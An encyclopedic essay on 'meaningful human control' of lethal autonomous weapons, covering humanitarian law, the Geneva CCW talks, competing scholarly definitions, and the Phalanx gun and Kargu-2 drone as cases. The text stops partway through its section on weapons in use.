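# Meaningful human control of lethal autonomous weapons: the treaty debate and public opinion

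## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Governments, soldiers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much control people must keep over such weapons. Campaigners proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and much of the argument since then has centred on it. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but by the close of their Review Conference in November 2026 they had not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

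The treaty debate is about who must control a weapon that picks its own targets, and how closely. One claim in the debate is that lay publics hold more nuanced views on this than states express in negotiations. To test that claim, we need to know what the weapons are, what the law already requires of the people who use them, and how far the rules of the Geneva talks shape their outcome.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

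Some small unmanned aircraft carry a warhead and are built to destroy air-defence radars. A crew launches one towards a stretch of enemy territory, where it circles while its sensor compares incoming signals with the stored signature of a certain type of radar. When a signal matches, the aircraft dives into the source. The crew chooses a type of object, an area and a length of time, but nobody chooses the particular radar that is hit.

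The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines a weapon as autonomous in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) if sensor readings trigger the strike on the basis of a generalized "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will set off the strike, or exactly when and where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so a landmine that goes off under a footstep counts as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the Geneva body that discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), has provisionally settled on similar wording. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without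 intervention.

A remotely piloted drone is less autonomous than a mine because its pilot, who may be on another continent, watches the video feed, chooses one vehicle and fires at it. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such drones, as well as weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in locking on to a target that a person has already defined. It also excludes decision-support software, which might sift surveillance data and recommend a list of buildings to attack, because a person still has to order each strike. This last distinction can be unclear in practice, because an officer who approves a long list at a few seconds per entry has formally selected every target but had little time to assess each one.

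### In, on and out of the loop

Officials often describe human control by saying where a person stands in relation to "the loop", meaning the process that ends in an attack. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban, set out the usual definitions:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
- With a human on the loop, it does both by itself, while an operator oversees it and can override it.
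- With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction.

Human Rights Watch uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" for out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons with so little supervision that the human makes almost no difference. The United States Department of Defense directive classifies every human-supervised autonomous weapon as autonomous, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC, the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, pointed out (2013). A well-supervised gun could therefore count as autonomous under the American definition without being "fully autonomous" under the Human Rights Watch one.

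In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the department should drop the labels altogether. DiNapoli's first objection is that people can define the loop as broadly or narrowly as they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which brakes automatically when the car in front slows down, is in the loop if the loop means the whole task of driving, but only on it if the loop means just controlling speed and distance. The same problem arises with the drone "wingmen" that the US Air Force is developing. A pilot in a crewed aircraft would choose tactics for them to carry out. Some would say that pilot is on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who only gives the initial order as out of it.

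Even a familiar missile can be classed as having a human in the loop or out of it. *Principles into Practice* describes the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and steers into it. The pilot is in the loop if that means the decision to launch, but not if it means the guidance. The ICRC's test is less ambiguous here, since the pilot chose the target and the missile only locked on to it.

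DiNapoli also complains that the labels set no threshold for the quality of human involvement, hide what people do earlier, in design and planning, and poorly describe how people and complex machines work together. The first complaint seems the most damaging. A commander who activates a weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, and cannot recall it, is out of the loop, but may have a far better idea of what it will hit than an operator who is in the loop with one button and two seconds to press it.

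### The three rules that matter most

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It has no rules specific to autonomous weapons, but it applies to them as it does to any other weapon. Most of the argument about them concerns three of its rules.

*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians, civilian objects, or soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In one of the ICRC's examples, a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may also strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

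*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. It may be lawful to destroy a radar in an empty field but unlawful to destroy the same radar beside a crowded clinic.

*Precautions in attack* require the attacker to do everything feasible to check the target, limit civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a commander plans to strike a bus requisitioned by troops, then learns that the troops have left and the bus is carrying passengers again, the commander has to cancel the strike.

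All three depend on facts that can change within minutes. A tank is a military objective by its nature and tends to remain one, but a requisitioned bus is one only while the army is using it. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. Someone firing a rifle can judge these facts at the moment of firing, but according to the ICRC, the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge them at activation, for every strike that might follow across the whole area and period of operation.

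The ICRC thinks users can do this only under tight limits. It wants a treaty that bans weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of use, restrict use where civilians are present, and require effective supervision. Diplomats call this combination of bans and regulation the two-tier approach.

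Not all of this is settled law. The ICRC concedes that states disagree about when an "attack" begins, and much of its reasoning assumes that it begins when the weapon is activated. It also concedes that present use is fairly restrained, since armies mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with an operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC worries about where practice is heading.

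Some states argue instead that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian casualties. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), Russia, India and the United States made this case at a Geneva session in July 2022, and Russia added that such weapons cannot "panic" as humans do. Cuba replied that a tendency to panic might be a good thing. If a machine made fewer errors than frightened soldiers do, that would bear directly on proportionality and precautions. But a commander, who has to answer for the strike, cannot tell from a low average error rate what a weapon will hit in a particular attack.

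### A treaty that runs on consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. The convention contains general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. Any state party may propose a further protocol. The United Nations disarmament office, UNODA, cites the laser protocol of 1995 as a case in which states banned a weapon before anyone had used it. Advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons have hoped to do roughly the same. A new protocol would not automatically bind every party to the convention. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) lists 128 parties to the convention and 111 to the laser protocol.

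CCW bodies decide by consensus, which is weaker than unanimity. As Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, consensus exists when no state formally objects. A government can let a text pass while disliking parts of it, and can put its reservations on record. The rule has helped keep militarily significant states in the negotiations, including some that see no need for new law on autonomous weapons, but it has also made substantive progress difficult. Twice before, frustrated governments took an issue to a separate process, which led to the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008).

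Consensus also makes it hard to infer governments' positions from the diplomatic record. An agreed text contains what the least willing government would tolerate, so it may fall well short of what most governments want. A blocked text can hide how many governments opposed it. Ebo and Prizeman observe that in the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body, states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects. Any comparison of diplomats' views with the public's therefore has to include what individual states have said as well as what the group has adopted.

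### The talks from 2013 to 2023

In 2013 the CCW's states parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. UNODA's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reproduces the mandate, which was only to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. The experts met for four days in May 2014 under a French chair, and again in 2015 and 2016. Attendance was high even though the meetings could not make decisions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition that seeks a ban, counted 87 states in 2014, 90 in 2015 and 94 in 2016. *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes the need to keep meaningful human control over attacks as the main point of common ground in 2014.

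The Review Conference of December 2016 replaced the informal meetings with the GGE, according to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2017). The group is "open-ended", meaning that every state party may take part, and other states, international organisations and campaigners may attend. It first met in November 2017. By 2018, it was considering four options, according to the online tracker Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of human-machine interaction and existing law, or no new legal measures.

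The group's main product in these years was a set of eleven guiding principles, which the states parties endorsed in November 2019. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019) lists them. Under these principles, IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons, and humans retain responsibility for decisions on their use because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. Weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. States must review the legality of new weapons, assess and mitigate risks, and consider safeguards against hacking, terrorist acquisition and proliferation. They should also consider how the technology could help them uphold the law, and their policies should not treat machines as persons or hamper peaceful uses of autonomy. Another principle is that the CCW is an appropriate forum for the issue.

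Article 36 (2019), a British disarmament organisation, noted that the 2019 list added only one principle to the ten from the year before. Under the new principle, human-machine interaction "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. How much interaction is enough depends on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. The principle sets no minimum, and none of the eleven principles uses the phrase "meaningful human control" or bans any particular autonomous weapon. Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that did not were both able to accept them.

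After that the group struggled to agree on anything of substance. Its 2020 round ended in April 2021 with a chair's summary instead of a substantive report, and later that year it failed to agree on recommendations for the December Review Conference. Human Rights Watch reports that the vast majority of states at the conference called for a binding instrument, while Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those opposed. Human Rights Watch campaigns for such an instrument and by then wanted states to leave the CCW, so its judgment of the forum is partisan. In the end, the conference told the group to "consider proposals" and to elaborate possible measures by consensus.

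In March 2022, weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying its representatives could not travel to Geneva. The group spent two of its five days on procedure and the other three in informal session behind closed doors. Although a single state had been able to cause this, the report of the GGE on LAWS (2022) still required the group to work, and to adopt its report, by consensus.

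According to Digital Watch, the group concluded in its fuller 2023 report that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, must train operators adequately, and must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law. Late that year the states parties gave the group a new task for 2024 and 2025, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Reaching Critical Will complained that states had discussed the mandate only behind closed doors and partly after hours.

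### Two ways of asking the public

Public opinion is relevant to the law because the Martens Clause, a provision of IHL, refers to the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule applies. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons would probably contravene the clause. Evidence about public opinion comes from polls and survey experiments. A poll asks everyone the same question and reports the share who give each answer. A survey experiment divides people at random into groups and changes one thing in what each group reads. Suppose one group reads only that an army plans to use an autonomous weapon, and another also reads that the weapon hits fewer civilians than human soldiers do. If 60 per cent object in the first group and 45 per cent in the second, the added fact accounts for the 15-point difference, give or take chance variation.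 A good poll can estimate how many people in a country object, though the estimate may depend on the question's wording. An experiment shows what affects people's views, but it cannot show how many people in the country would object unless its participants resemble the population.

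## The 2013 proposal for meaningful human control and later definitions

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 questioned the value of that promise in a paper it released on 23 April, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London (Article 36, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013).

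Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compares the minister's words with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note describes a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL. The ministry could therefore promise human control while leaving room for a weapon that attacked without human approval. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets a weapon's mission, so there is always human control in a loose sense. The promise would not exclude any weapon unless it specified what kind of control was required.

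Article 36 listed three minimum requirements for meaningful human control. First, the people planning and carrying out an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was proposed as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have in that area. Second, a human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for what happens. These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may include several objects, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

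The proposal rests on two premises, though the 2013 paper does not set them out as such. Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford, and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, did so in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for delegates in Geneva. The first premise is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should, without clearly understanding what is going on, is not really in control. Article 36 (2015) had already made the second point in a briefing for British members of parliament.

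The premise about acceptability is partly a claim about public attitudes, so polls are relevant to it. The premise about the button shapes the proposal more, because it rules out adding a button as the easiest way to comply.

The idea spread quickly. Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war". International Business Times' *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reports that of 26 nations, only the United Kingdom said existing law was sufficient.

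### Lawful judgement

One of the three main reasons supporters give for human control is that the law requires judgements only people can make. No formula, for example, fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes disproportionate. Article 36 argued that proportionality requires a moral judgement by someone who is free to obey the law or break it, and that the ministry was wrong to treat this as a difficult software problem.

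Horowitz and Scharre (2015) raise an objection in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If an army could use an autonomous weapon in full compliance with the law, they ask, what problem would an additional requirement of human control solve? The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further and holds that such weapons are justified if they would cause fewer deaths than human soldiers do.

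Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini (2021) reply that machines make different mistakes from people. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Any attentive person would catch such errors, however accurate the machine is on average. This is a good reason for a human check wherever the person has the time and information to make one. It does not support Article 36's larger claim that people should make legal judgements even if a machine would make them equally well. To defend that claim, campaigners need an argument based on responsibility or dignity.

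### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, with no targeting error or confusion in its orders. He asks whom we should try for the war crime.

Sparrow considers three candidates for blame: the programmers, the commander and the machine. The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they could not predict everything a machine that learns from experience will do. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The case for blaming the commander who sent the aircraft out is stronger, since we hold commanders responsible for artillery shells that go astray. But if the machine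 chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish the commander for a choice he or she did not control. The machine itself could not be punished unless it could suffer. If it could suffer in the relevant way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be morally no better than sending a soldier.

Sparrow concludes that nobody could justly be held responsible, and that using such weapons would therefore be unethical. His argument also assumes that someone must be able to answer for each death in war. Sparrow regards this as the least we owe an enemy, and thinks that without it we treat enemies "like vermin". He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who have too much autonomy for their commanders to control them fully, but too little understanding to bear responsibility themselves. He does not extend the argument to the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007, which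 he thought were still comparable to other long-range weapons.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Kony and his adult lieutenants were clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that giving a dangerous task to someone not competent to perform it is negligence, and that the negligent are responsible for the result. A commander who deployed a nearly autonomous robot would be responsible for the same reason.

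Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault. An engineer may build a bridge to withstand all reasonably likely conditions, and a flood expected once in 300 years may still destroy it. If the standard was sensible and everyone met it, nobody is to blame for the deaths. They think we should judge killer robots the same way, by asking whether the standard of reliability is high enough and whether the risks fall fairly on those who bear them. Public authorities would have to set that standard.

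This seems a convincing answer to Sparrow about moral responsibility, but criminal liability requires more. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, describes a well-trained operator who makes an informed decision to deploy a well-tested weapon, which then does something unexpected that amounts to a serious violation of IHL. It is clear who was in charge, but nobody can be convicted under international criminal law because nobody acted wilfully.

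Crootof's example also challenges a claim made by campaigners. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) that requiring such control would avoid the accountability gap, but in her example a person has exercised a good deal of control and the gap remains. She would fill it with "war torts", a system of international liability that would compensate victims. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that compensation cannot replace punishment, because a criminal conviction condemns the act on behalf of the international community. They would instead require enough control over the choice of targets that a court could find intent or knowledge.

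### Human dignity

According to the argument from dignity, an autonomous killing is wrong because no human being has considered whether the person should die. This objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake and whose commander accepted all the blame. The philosopher Peter Asaro made a version of the argument in 2012. Horowitz and Scharre report that he derives a requirement of human judgement from the rights to human dignity in the Geneva Conventions and other documents. On this view, the law never needed to state the requirement because, until recently, force could not be used without direct human control.

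*Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), which addresses Sparrow's later work, argues that autonomous weapons do not differ from accepted ones in this regard. Gunners who shell a map reference do not consider the individuals there, and few people think this makes artillery an affront to dignity.

Sparrow had already conceded part of the point in *Robots and respect*, the article being criticized. He accepts that the argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, whether its use is disrespectful depends on an "essentially conventional" account of what respect requires. He still thinks this is enough to justify a ban.

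That is probably the best reply available, but it makes the argument depend partly on whether people regard death by autonomous weapon as degrading, since conventions differ between societies and can change over time. Researchers have asked people about this. The argument also covers only attacks that kill people, because objects such as an unoccupied radar are not owed respect.

### Four definitions

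Horowitz and Scharre start from how soldiers use weapons today. They object to a test proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, under which a commander must have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of quickly calling off the attack. The test would outlaw thrown stones, which cannot be called back, and catapults, whose crews could not see everything around the target. People have accepted these weapons for centuries, so the test does not identify what is new about autonomous ones.

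For a case that clearly lacks control, they describe someone who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on machines for information, but combines it with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether to fire. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that control is meaningful if three conditions hold:

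- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the operators have had the training, to ensure effective control.

Under this definition, one person may choose the target and another release the weapon, with each answerable for their own part. The weapon does not have to be recallable. The definition requires little beyond what a careful army would already do to comply with the law. CNAS (2015) told states in Geneva that it was describing how control works now, and it took no position on whether they should adopt the concept.

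Roff and Moyes name four elements of meaningful human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. Armies have to build in control through design and training before a war, exercise it during attacks and enforce it afterwards. The definition is quite permissive in one respect, since it allows another system to intervene instead of a person.

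In another respect, Roff and Moyes's definition is stricter than Horowitz and Scharre's. They want a person to make the legal judgement for each attack at the tactical level, where the fighting takes place. A general's broad orders are not enough, and the weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. Roff and Moyes infer this from a rule in the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol that places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

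Roff and Moyes acknowledge that nobody has settled how far apart targets can be, in distance or time, and still belong to one attack. If a day-long search of a whole province counts as a single attack, the commander has to make only one judgement. They see this as a reason for explicitly requiring human control, because otherwise armies could comply with the law by interpreting "attack" more broadly.

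Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their definition on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that we are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is our own. For example, the behaviour of someone with a severe fear of open spaces does not respond to their reasons if they see every reason to run outside and help an injured neighbour but are unable to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to people and machines acting together, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

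Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If a commander would hold fire because there were children at the target, the system must detect children when they are present, not report them when they are absent, and act accordingly. Good test results do not prove that it will. In one experiment, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

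Their *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible. Nobody meets the condition if the programmers know the weapon's flaws but assume the commander is responsible, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

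Neither condition requires a person to be involved shortly before the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven differ on this point from Asaro, who wants a human decision close in time to each attack. But they doubted that the robots of 2018 could meet the tracking condition on a confused battlefield, or that commanders had the training to meet the tracing condition.

Amoroso and Tamburrini begin with the reasons for wanting control and give the human a role to match each one. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the person is someone a court could convict. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, takes decisions affecting people's lives. How much control these roles require depends on the circumstances, so Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-level scale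 from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

- **Level 1:** a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **Level 2:** a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- **Level 3:** a program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
- **Level 4:** a program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can call off the attack.
- **Level 5:** a program selects and attacks targets in line with goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

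By default, armies would have to stay at levels 1 and 2. States could agree on exceptions based on what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable for a system that only defends against objects such as incoming missiles. Level 3 might be acceptable for a planned strike, or for crewed targets in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the limits on time and space are tight enough that the choice of target can still be reliably traced to a person.

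### One attack under four definitions

Suppose a commander wants to destroy three truck-mounted rocket launchers. Recent pictures show them parked in fields a few kilometres from a village, and launchers of this type usually stay put for several hours. The commander, who knows the weapon well, sends an aircraft to search a hundred square kilometres for two hours and strike anything that matches the launchers' profile. The aircraft has passed its tests, but it cannot recognise civilians. The commander can call it back but receives no pictures from it. After ninety minutes, one launcher drives into the village, where the aircraft destroys it and the house next to it.

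Horowitz and Scharre would probably say that the commander had meaningful control, because the commander made a conscious, informed decision to launch and had good reason to expect lawful strikes, and the weapon worked as designed. They would probably consider the launcher's movement bad luck, as if a bus had driven into the path of a shell.

The attack probably doesn't meet Roff and Moyes's definition of meaningful human control. The commander's information was out of date by the time of the strike, and the power to recall the aircraft was of little use without any way of knowing when to use it. If the launchers were far enough apart for the strikes on them to count as separate attacks, the aircraft also went from one attack to the next without an order.

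Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is met, because the commander understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for it. Their tracking condition is not met if the commander would have wanted to spare the village, because the aircraft could not respond to that reason. Oddly, a commander who did not care about the villagers might meet it. The two accept this kind of result. They describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, and conclude that the attack is under meaningful human control and that the commander is plainly guilty. Control in their sense makes someone responsible for an attack even when the attack is wrong.

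Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject the attack before the aircraft took off, because it is a level 5 search over a wide area for vehicles with people in them. It would still be a level 5 search even if all three launchers stayed in the fields.

If the attack were limited to ten minutes over one square kilometre of empty desert, where the commander has just seen a single launcher, most of the disagreement would disappear. Even Amoroso and Tamburrini might accept it, because the commander had in effect chosen the target. None of the four would treat a two-second press of an "approve" button as meaningful control in itself. They disagree mainly about when human judgement has to be exercised. Horowitz and Scharre allow all of it to happen before launch, while Roff and Moyes require it for every attack, and Amoroso and Tamburrini normally require it for every target. Santoni de Sio and van den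 Hoven accept any timing, provided the machine reliably carries out that judgement.

### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

A treaty that required "meaningful human control" without defining it would not settle whether the two-hour search was allowed. Crootof imagines three states that could all sign such a treaty. One thinks the phrase means that a person must approve each action, another that a person must be able to veto each action, and the third that writing the software is control enough. They might also disagree about what people must control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points out that the phrase could refer to weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks.

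More detailed definitions only partly help. Crootof notes that states that adopted the CNAS definition would argue about the meaning of "informed" decisions, "sufficient" information and "proper" training instead of "meaningful" control.

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion piece in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Arthur Holland Michel (2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock in Geneva. He finds it too passive as well as too vague. The rules under discussion would require ways to intervene and a responsible chain of command, but an army could have both and never use them, and a kill switch that nobody touches gives no actual control. He prefers "mindful" human control, under which the user is present, conscious, undistracted and aware of how tiredness or bias may be affecting their judgement. A weapon's interface could encourage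 this, for example by making the user check other sources for civilians before approving a strike. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has proposed a similar change, to "meaningful human deliberation".

The complaint about passivity is fair when applied to rules that only require mechanisms to exist, but less fair to the original idea. Article 36 has described meaningful human control as legal decision-making and "deliberative moral reasoning" by people for each attack, which is close to what Holland Michel and Drinkall want. "Mindful" is also not obviously more precise. Our commander may have been mindful when launching the aircraft, but it is unclear from the word whether anyone had to be mindful ninety minutes later. Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to change the phrase and makes what seems a more useful proposal, that investigators could at least assess mindfulness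 by asking whether the user was attentive or trusted the machine uncritically.

Defenders of the phrase say it is deliberately open. Article 36 (2016) says it has always presented the phrase as a way to structure the debate. According to Roff and Moyes, "meaningful" mainly signals that states still have to work out together what kind of control is necessary, and where to draw the line is a political choice. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate", the word the United States favours, because it thought "appropriate" made the standard depend on context, whereas "meaningful" expressed a general principle.

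Crootof herself thinks the vagueness may be a strength. States often find it easier to agree on a broad principle first and argue about its content later. They agreed on a right to life, for example, but still disagree about what it means for abortion and capital punishment. A broad standard can also adapt to technology nobody foresaw. The law of war already contains two such standards, which forbid weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Both clearly exclude some weapons and leave room for disagreement about others.

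Her one limit is that nobody should interpret meaningful human control in a way that weakens distinction, proportionality or precautions. If a guided missile would endanger fewer civilians than a bomber with a human pilot, the commander should not have to send the bomber just because it involves more human control. This is sensible, but it assumes without argument that people who accept the argument from dignity are wrong to think human control matters even when it does not save lives.

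The case for an open standard is strongest at the start of a negotiation. Once the standard is law, Crootof expects states to work out what it requires through their legal reviews of new weapons. But Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that the criteria may differ between states or change within a state over time, and Article 36 complained in 2013 that the United Kingdom did not publish its reviews. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose combining a general requirement of meaningful human control with specific exceptions that states negotiate.

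The history of landmines suggests that a general standard may not be enough. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate by nature. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not indiscriminate. The general rule could not settle the dispute, so the states that wanted a ban had to write a treaty specifically prohibiting anti-personnel mines.

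## Human control in three kinds of weapon already in use

Weapons already in use differ in when people exercise judgement, which is also the point on which scholarly definitions of meaningful human control differ most. A warship's captain decides in advance to let a defensive gun fire by itself. A drone pilot may choose the target and let software control the last part of the flight. An officer using target-recommendation software makes the final decision on each strike, at least formally, but may have only a few seconds to make it.

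### A ship's close-in gun

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that protects warships against missiles that have got past their other defences. The United States Navy first installed it in 1980. According to the Navy's fact sheet *MK 15*, Phalanx "automatically detects, evaluates, tracks, engages and performs kill assessment" against anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft. An operator in the ship's combat information centre can put it in automatic mode, in which the computer picks the threat, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target, or in manual mode, in which a person fires. The operator can also override the gun to break off an engagement.

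The automatic mode is there for speed. NavWeaps, a naval reference site, describes an early version that ranked the first six threats it detected at about 9,100 metres and opened fire at about 3,600. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the distance between those points in about 18 seconds and would hit the ship 12 seconds later. At twice the speed of sound, those times fall to about eight and five seconds. A person approving each burst would have to read the display, rule out a friendly aircraft and press the button in that time, possibly for several missiles at once. NAVSEA, the navy's engineering command, says close-in weapons are built to respond faster than humans can react.

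The captain's judgement therefore has to come earlier, in deciding whether to switch the gun to automatic. At that point the captain can take minutes or hours to consider how likely an attack is and which friendly ships and aircraft are nearby. The captain doesn't know which missile the gun will fire at, or when, but knows a good deal about what it could hit, because it reaches only a few kilometres from the ship. The gun also holds only 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute, so it runs out after about 21 seconds of firing. An operator with an override is unlikely to spot a mistaken engagement and stop it within five seconds, but may well prevent a second one.

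This arrangement works because very few things that fly fast and low towards a warship are civilian. The current version of Phalanx can also engage small boats, helicopters and drones. A speedboat heading for a warship might belong to an attacker or to a fisherman who has not understood the warning, and radar alone cannot show which. So a captain who is willing to leave the gun on automatic against missiles has good reason to want a person to identify boats.

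People also misidentify targets. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). An automatic gun should therefore be compared with a crew under the same time pressure, and that crew would probably do worse against a supersonic missile.

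### Drones that complete an attack alone

It is much harder to establish what happened with drones than with Phalanx, because soldiers can often fly the same aircraft by remote control or let software take over, and the wreckage rarely shows which they did.

The best-known claim comes from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo reported to the Security Council on fighting the year before. It wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had attacked the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar with weapons including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon system and said such systems were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

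The panel did not say that this was the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone, though many newspapers took it that way. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that was choosing its own targets, or explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. The manufacturer, STM, rejected the story, and its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. STM's denial does not settle the question either, because the company had earlier promoted the drone's image processing and machine learning to buyers, and by 2021 it had obvious reasons to play them down.

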